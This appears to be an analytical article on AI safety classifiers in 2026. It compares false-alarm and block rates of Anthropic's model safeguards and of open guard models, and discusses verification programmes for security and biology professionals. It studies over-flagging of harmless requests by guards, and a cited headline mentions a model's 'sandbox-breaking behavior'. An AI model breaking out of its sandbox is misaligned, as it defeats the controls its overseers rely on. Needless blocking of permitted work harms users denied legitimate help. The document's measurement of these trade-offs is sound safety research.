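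Anthropic's benchmark results give some idea of the size of the loss. *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next version in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 scores 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, and that Fable 5.1, the public version, scores 55.8%. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Some of the gap may be chance, but if the guards account for all of it, Fable 5.1 lost about one in twelve of the tasks it would otherwise have completed, even with another model answering in its place. Anthropic acknowledged that interventions probably lowered the public model's scores.

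Biologists could still use every model on 10 June that they had used on 8 June, so the guards did not remove any access they already had. This is a fair point in Anthropic's favour, but it weakens as their colleagues in other fields come to rely on the better model. It also does not address the objection of AI researchers to the hidden safeguard, which was that they could no longer trust the answers they did get.

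### Loosening the guards from July to November

Anthropic's next general model, Claude Opus 5, came out that summer with less restrictive classifiers. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected them to intervene roughly 85% less often than on Fable 5. Opus 5 could search source code for vulnerabilities, but penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), writing exploits and scanning compiled programs still triggered a fallback to Opus 4.8. Anthropic could loosen the classifiers partly because it had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks.

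The guard on Opus 5 uses the same two stages as the January design, a probe followed by a second model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and connected tools, and that any of these can trigger a fallback. A programmer who opens a file of old security notes could therefore cause a flag without asking anything about security.

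On 7 August Anthropic loosened the biology guard on Fable 5. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to exempt harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. A longer list of harmless topics had also helped the chemical-weapons guards of 2025. In Anthropic's testing, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Users should have noticed the change mainly on questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that professional biologists still could not use Fable 5 for research.

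In August, Anthropic said that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by 85% overall. In September, it said that the classifier fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the September wording is accurate, total biology-related fallbacks fell by less than 85%, because that figure leaves out the requests from professionals that the guard still blocks.

Fable 5.1 brought a similar change in cybersecurity, where Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of the drop came from a policy change that let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Only the rest can reflect a classifier that is better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Anthropic reported in the Fable 5.1 system card that the classifiers produced fewer false positives than Fable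 5's had at launch but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. The company had kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking.

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures from early testing in its chat, coding and office products. The new guards blocked about 55% fewer requests than those on Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic claimed that the safeguards were as robust as before, but the article gives no catch rate.

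| Date (2026) | Change | Figure from Anthropic | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 released | fallback in under 5% of sessions | no earlier model |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a stricter cyber classifier | more false alarms in coding, no number | Fable 5 at launch |
| July | Opus 5 released | roughly 85% fewer interventions expected | Fable 5 |
| 7 August | biology classifier retrained | about 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Fable 5 at launch |
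| September | Fable 5.1 released | around 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session | Fable 5's previous safeguards |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 released | about 55% fewer blocks | Fable 5.1 |

The three November percentages reveal something that Anthropic did not state. If c is the share of Fable 5.1's blocks that concerned cybersecurity, and biology accounted for the rest, then

0.60 × c + 0.40 × (1 − c) = 0.55

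which gives c = 0.75. About three quarters of the blocks on Fable 5.1 were therefore about cybersecurity. The percentages are rounded, so the true share could easily be 65% or 85%. On Fable 5.2 the biology share would have risen from a quarter to a third, because the biology blocks fell more slowly.

All but the first of these numbers are ratios, so a user can't tell from them alone how often she will trigger the guard. Multiplying them gives a rough estimate. Cyber blocks would have fallen to 0.4 × 0.4, or 16% of their original level, and biology blocks to 0.15 × 0.6, or 9%. With a starting rate of 5% of sessions, Fable 5.2's rate would be between 0.45% and 0.8%, or about one session in 220 to one in 125. The calculation mixes different units and products. It probably also understates the current cyber rate, since Fable 5.1's 60% reduction seems to be measured against July's stricter classifier,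 not the launch version. However, the starting rate was below 5%, which would lower the estimate.

Samuel Le Goff, a technology journalist, warns in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* that the 55% reduction in false positives comes from Anthropic's own tests and that users can't infer from it how likely their own requests are to be blocked. He mentions an independent evaluation in which a defensive request, for a plan to make an application harder to attack, still went to Opus 4.8.

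### Access for security and biology professionals

A guard that classifies requests by their text can't tell a hospital's security team apart from a criminal gang if both ask the same question. The obvious alternative is to check who is asking, and during 2026 Anthropic extended the exemptions it had given some customers in 2025.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program first gave vetted defenders reduced safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models, and *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that Mythos models would follow. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams could apply for Mythos 5.2. Customers on Claude Enterprise plans could also use it without joining the programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities. This gives defenders the stronger model's findings but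 not open-ended use of it.

Biologists waited longer for access. At the launch in June, Anthropic promised that some biomedical researchers could join an access programme within weeks. In August, it wrote in *Claude accelerates protein design* that it was still blocking life science research tasks in its most capable model and that a programme for scientists was one of its highest priorities. By the release of Fable 5.1, about twelve weeks after the launch, the Life Sciences Verification Program had enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government. Only US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1 then. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invited organisations to apply to both programmes, which it had recently expanded.

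OpenAI appears to have opened its security programme more widely. Through Trusted Access for Cyber, it offered the cyber abilities of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions to verified users who met "certain trust signals", starting in its coding tool Codex. A Hacker News commenter who quotes this passage from OpenAI contrasts it with the hand-picked list of Mythos customers and takes it to require only a simple identity check, though the mention of trust signals suggests that OpenAI checked somewhat more. A looser check admits more of the people whom the guard wrongly blocks, but it also makes it easier for impostors to get in.

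Verification also makes the flag rates harder to interpret. Suppose security firms account for 1% of Fable's sessions and a third of its blocks. If they all move to Mythos, Fable's block count falls by a third, although the classifier treats the remaining users the same as before. Those users include independent security researchers and doctoral students without an organisation to apply on their behalf, and the classifier's accuracy still determines which model answers them.

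## Open guard models tested on harmless text in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic decides how strict the guards on its Fable models are, and customers can at most apply for an exemption, but anyone who downloads an open guard model decides its strictness themselves. Developers of open guards released in 2025 and 2026 gave deployers finer control over strictness, and several groups tested the guards on harmless text. In those tests, guards that cover every kind of harm flagged a far larger share of ordinary conversation than the weapons guards do, and the guards' ranking changed from one test set to the next.

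### Letting the deployer choose

Alibaba released Qwen3Guard in 2025, after training it on 1.19 million labelled prompts and answers. It sorts text into safe, unsafe and controversial. Strict mode treats controversial text as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. NVIDIA had earlier trained two separate guards to handle its similar "Needs Caution" label, one treating such text as unsafe and the other as safe. Because Qwen3Guard labels controversial text separately, a company can use the same model in strict mode for a children's homework app and in loose mode for a tool for crime novelists.

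Strict mode flags everything that loose mode flags, plus the controversial cases. Loose mode therefore raises fewer false alarms but also catches less harmful text. The size of both drops depends on how much of a product's traffic is controversial, which a deployer can find out by counting the labels on a sample and reading some of the texts.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, also from 2025, judges text by a policy that the deployer writes, and explains its verdict. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *TRACE* that it flagged a harmless question about investment products as inappropriate financial advice. That category in their policy covers "biased, inaccurate, or reckless responses", so it hardly applies to a question. A bank with this problem could add a sentence to its policy saying that customers may ask about investments, and test the new wording the same day.

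Operators can't rely on the explanations to identify the exact words behind a flag. Wu and colleagues compared the words in each explanation with the passage that annotators had marked as the reason for the label. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 10.7 for prompts, though a good paraphrase would also score low.

In November 2026 another Alibaba team, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), offered a third kind of control in *PGuard*. Their guard estimates a probability for each of 29 kinds of harm and flags a text when any probability passes the threshold for that harm. In one version, the threshold for prompts is 65% for dangerous weapons and only 10% for defamation. A man's question about whether he may call his landlord a crook in an online review could easily score above 10% for defamation. A consumer-advice site that keeps getting such flags can raise the defamation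 threshold and leave the other 28 alone.

PGuard reads the guarded model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does. At each token it mixes the activations from three layers, with weights that change from token to token:

x_t = g₁ × h₁ + g₂ × h₂ + g₃ × h₃

Here h₁ to h₃ are the activations at that token in the three layers, and the weights g₁ to g₃ add up to 1. The simplest version of PGuard classifies each token from this mixture alone. Two other versions also use a running summary of the earlier tokens, computed with moving averages in one and a small recurrent network in the other.

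The summary reduced false alarms. On harmless answers to prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench, the simplest version flagged 7.1% with one guarded model and 6.4% with another, while the versions with a summary flagged between 4.2% and 4.5%. The summary versions also had higher F1 scores on sets that contain harmful answers, so a more lenient threshold can't fully explain the drop. Cunningham and colleagues had shown that averaging over tokens lets a probe catch more attacks at a fixed false-positive rate, and these results show a corresponding drop in false alarms.

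### Harmless traffic

Lin and colleagues also ran PGuard and other guards on text they treated as harmless, including WildChat and a set of instructions written by a language model, called Alpaca. They ran both forms of Qwen3Guard in strict mode. Gen writes a verdict on a complete text, and Stream scores tokens as they arrive. PolyGuard is a guard for 17 languages from Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute, and YuFeng-XGuard is an Alibaba guard that explains its verdicts. The table shows the percentages flagged.

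| Guard | Alpaca prompts | WildChat prompts | XSTest prompts | OR-Bench prompts | WildChat answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 0.43 | 13.02 | 12.88 | 7.71 | 3.94 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict | 0.39 | 9.95 | 10.46 | 4.50 | 1.94 |
| WildGuard | 0.62 | 5.47 | 1.07 | 8.64 | 1.43 |
| PolyGuard | 0.55 | 14.98 | 3.82 | 8.72 | 10.42 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.24 | 10.32 | 7.65 | 0.30 | 4.16 |
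| PGuard, range over six versions | 0.24–0.56 | 7.04–9.55 | 10.06–17.77 | 2.18–17.69 | 4.43–5.44 |

Averaged over Alpaca and WildChat, PGuard flagged fewer harmless prompts than strict Qwen3Guard but slightly more harmless answers. It flagged 3.7% to 5.1% of prompts and 2.3% to 2.8% of answers, compared with 6.7% and 2.2% for Qwen3Guard-Gen and 5.2% and 1.0% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

Every guard in the table flagged well under 1% of the Alpaca prompts and between 5% and 15% of the WildChat prompts. An average of the two rates wouldn't represent any real product, and a chat service's traffic is much more like WildChat. Some of the WildChat flags are probably correct, since that dataset's labels are automatic, but even if half were, strict Qwen3Guard-Gen would still flag more than one harmless prompt in twenty.

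Checking flagged text with a second guard can remove many false alarms. One version of PGuard flagged 0.215% of about 28,500 harmless answers from the Alpaca set, or about 61. YuFeng-XGuard then checked only those answers and flagged 16 of them. YuFeng-XGuard alone would have flagged 0.144% of the full set, so the pair raised fewer false alarms than either guard alone. On a set of jailbreaks, the pair caught as many harmful answers as PGuard alone, but judging by the percentages, that set contained only 22 harmful answers.

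Meta's Llama Guard 4 (2025), a 12-billion-parameter model, also reads images. It flagged only 0.47% of harmless prompts that combined an image with text, and 0.68% of the answers, but its average F1 on sets with harmful image prompts was also low, at 0.474. A version of PGuard reached 0.741 and flagged 0.11% of the harmless prompts. Llama Guard 4 seems to flag little harmless content partly because it flags little content of any kind.

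### Eighteen guards on prompts, reasoning and answers

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, and a guard may have to judge that text too. In August 2026 Wu and colleagues, at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco, published a benchmark that covers prompts, reasoning and answers. They sampled 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, taking the harmful ones from S-Eval, a safety benchmark, and the harmless ones from WildChat. Four models answered them, two with their usual safety training and two edited to remove their tendency to refuse. This gave 5,000 usable sets of prompt, reasoning and answer. Three large language models labelled each text by majority vote, and people reviewed the cases where no model in the majority could quote a passage to support the label.

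The 18 guards had the most trouble judging reasoning, with an average F1 of 66.3%, compared with 70.5% for answers and 75.8% for prompts. A likely cause is that models often restate and consider a dangerous request before declining it, so their reasoning contains alarming words even when it gives no dangerous help.

| Guard | F1, prompts | F1, reasoning | F1, answers | More common error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
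| ShieldGemma 9B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 57.9% | flags harmless text |
| Llama Guard 2 | 70.5% | 63.7% | 63.4% | flags harmless text |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.5% | 50.7% | 62.9% | misses harm |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 87.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% | misses harm |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4% | 75.7% | 83.6% | not stated |
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2% | 82.6% | 84.2% | balanced on prompts |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% | balanced on reasoning and answers |

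Even the balanced guards raise many false alarms. PolyGuard flagged 9.1% of harmless prompts and missed 9.6% of harmful ones. YuFeng-XGuard flagged 15.8% of harmless reasoning and 14.8% of harmless answers.

The two guards that over-flagged most were ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2, whose false-positive rates were much higher than their miss rates on all three kinds of text. A minimum for those rates follows from F1. Suppose a guard makes both errors at the same rate e. With 57% of the prompts harmful,

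F1 = 1.14 × (1 − e) / (1.14 × (1 − e) + e)

ShieldGemma 9B's F1 of 60.5% gives e = 43%. Its false-positive rate was higher than its miss rate, so it must have flagged more than 43% of the harmless prompts. By the same calculation, Llama Guard 2 flagged more than 32% of them, compared with a false-positive rate of 4.0% on Meta's internal tests.

Some of these errors may come from the labels. On the subset of disguised prompts, both sizes of ShieldGemma had identical scores for all three kinds of text in both languages, which would happen if both flagged everything. In that case, their F1 of 47% on the prompts means that only about 31% of those prompts were labeled "unsafe", although the team took both its harmful prompts and its disguises from S-Eval. Flagging a disguised harmful request would then often count as a false alarm. The subset is probably too small to account for a rate above 43%.

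### Why the order of the guards keeps changing

In the PGuard tests, PolyGuard had the second-lowest false-alarm rate on XSTest and the highest on WildChat. YuFeng-XGuard flagged 0.30% of OR-Bench prompts and WildGuard flagged 8.64%, but on XSTest WildGuard's false-alarm rate was one-seventh of YuFeng-XGuard's. WildGuard did well on XSTest because the Allen Institute generated some of the model's harmless training prompts from XSTest's categories.

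*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, October 2026) starts from a guard that writes out the best harmless reading of a prompt, then the best harmful reading, and then compares them. For the question "How do I put down an old dog at home?", the harmless reading is that an owner wants a vet to visit, and the harmful one is that someone has a grudge against a neighbour's pet. Considering both readings should help with the prompts that guards over-flag, but writing out the reasoning for every message is slow.

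The team's guard, LR-Guard, learns to compare the harmless and harmful readings of a prompt without writing out the comparison. The team added 32 special tokens to the end of each prompt, 8 for the harmless reading, 8 for the harmful one and 16 for the comparison. They trained the model so that its internal state at those tokens resembled the slower guard's state at the matching stage of its reasoning. LR-Guard processes all 32 tokens at once, which made it about 19 times as fast when it handled one prompt at a time. A second component can turn the internal state back into readable reasoning so that people can inspect a verdict.

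The team trained a separate version of LR-Guard on each of three datasets and tested every version on all three. The design and the underlying Llama model stayed the same.

| Training data | F1 on Aegis 2.0 | F1 on WildGuardMix | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Each version of LR-Guard scored highest on the data it had trained on, 5 to 13 points above the next best. The slower guard used as its teacher was within 1.4 points of LR-Guard in every column when both had trained on the same data. The choice of training data therefore mattered much more than the design, and any comparison on one public benchmark favours guards trained on similar data. F1 also does not show whether LR-Guard's gains came from raising fewer false alarms or from catching more harmful text.

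The share of harmful items in a test also affects how guards rank. In the test by Wu and colleagues, a guard that flagged every prompt would have had an F1 of 72.6%, and it would also have had a good F1 in NVIDIA's test. Six of the 18 guards that Wu and colleagues tested scored below 72.6%, including Llama Guard 4, although it is more useful to a deployer than a guard that blocks every message. On a set with few harmful prompts, guards with few false alarms would rank higher.

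The results for Llama Guard 2 are the hardest to reconcile. Rao and colleagues found that it blocked almost no harmless prompts, but two years later another team found it to be one of the worst over-flaggers. The two tests used different prompts, and half of the languages differed, but the gap is so wide that the teams probably also ran the guard with different settings. A deployer can find out how often the guard over-flags in a particular product by testing it on a few thousand of that product's messages.

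### Broad guards beside the weapons guards

Cunningham and colleagues set most of their weapons guards to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Qwen3Guard-Gen in strict mode flagged about 13% and PGuard about 7% to 9.5%, but these guards cover many more kinds of content. CBRN weapons are part of one of PGuard's 29 categories, which also include swearing, unqualified medical advice and breaches of "widely held moral norms". If a guard wrongly flagged 0.1% of WildChat for each of 29 categories, with no overlap, it would flag 2.9% in total. The number of categories therefore explains much of the gap, though PGuard's actual rate was still at least twice that 2.9%.

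Messages that break a broad policy are also more common than those that break a narrow one, so a larger share of a broad guard's flags can be correct. Suppose 2% of messages break a general policy, and a guard catches 90% of them and flags 7% of the rest. About one flag in five is then correct, compared with one in 26 in the earlier example of a weapons guard that flags 0.05% of conversations. The broad guard still interrupts about 69 harmless messages in every 1,000 messages it checks.

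Qwen3Guard and Anthropic's guards probably raise false alarms for different users. Lin and colleagues tested the open guards on the biology questions in WMDP, of which Anthropic's Opus 4 guards had blocked 64.6%. Qwen3Guard-Gen had an F1 of 0.085, which means it flagged about 4% of the questions if all of them count as harmful. The same calculation gives 4% to 38% for PGuard, depending on its version and the guarded model. A microbiologist would probably have had far fewer requests refused with Qwen3Guard than with Anthropic's guards, while a novelist writing a violent scene would probably have had more.

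### Blocks by the guard and refusals by the model

All these tests score the guard alone, but users interact with the guard and the guarded model together, and the model may refuse the same prompts. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues counted refusals by the guard and by the model separately. They reported that one guard's share of the refusals was 0%, 41% to 45%, or 99%, although the guard, the harmful requests and the grading stayed the same.

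The guard's share of the refusals depended on the text it received. It was 0% when the requests came in a form the guard couldn't read, and the model did all the refusing. It was 41% to 45% when the guard read what an attacker would really send. The 99% figure came from a flawed test in which the evaluators gave the guard the plain request behind each disguised attack, which no guard in a live product has. In another comparison, two guarded systems refused similar numbers of harmful requests, 100 and 91 of 100, but one guard produced 99 of the refusals and the other produced none.

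The team also measured how often two guards from 2024 blocked plainly written prompts, 100 of each kind. The two columns on harmful answers are for a small Qwen model that refuses most harmful requests on its own.

| Guard | Harmful prompts blocked | Hard harmless prompts blocked | Ordinary harmless prompts blocked | Harmful answers without guard | Harmful answers with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
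| WildGuard | 100 | 78 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

WildGuard's 100 blocks prevented three harmful answers. If 1% of this model's traffic were harmful, then in 10,000 prompts the guard would prevent three harmful answers and block about 1,290 harmless prompts, or 430 for each harmful answer prevented. At WildGuard's 5.47% flag rate on WildChat, it would block about 180 harmless prompts for each harmful answer prevented. By contrast, another model gave harmful answers to 60 of 100 requests, and a third guard cut that to 2.

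Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the share of refusals does not measure the guard's effect, because the model might have refused a blocked prompt anyway. In the four of their tests where the guard read real attacks, it blocked 28 to 30 of 100 prompts, but successful attacks fell by only 9 to 20 percentage points. On net, between a third and two thirds of the blocks stopped a harmful answer. Measuring the effect requires running the same prompts without the guard.

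The same comparison works for harmless prompts. Take the 100 hard harmless prompts, of which WildGuard blocked 78. Suppose, for illustration, that the model refuses 4 of the 22 that get through, and that it refuses 30 of the 100 when it runs without a guard. Then 26 of those 30 must be among the blocked prompts, and the other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Model would refuse | Model would answer | Total |
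|---|---|---|---|
| Guard blocks | 26 | 52 | 78 |
| Guard lets through | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The whole system refuses 82 harmless prompts. The guard blocks 78 of them (95%), but the model would have refused 26 of those anyway, so the guard causes only 52 refusals (63%). With a perfect guard, 52 users would get answers and the model would still refuse the other 30. Retraining only the model would help just 4 of those 30 users, because the guard would still block the other 26. These counts assume that the model treats each prompt the same way with and without the guard. Models often vary from run to run, so an evaluator should repeat the unguarded run several times before deciding whether to retrain the guard or the model.
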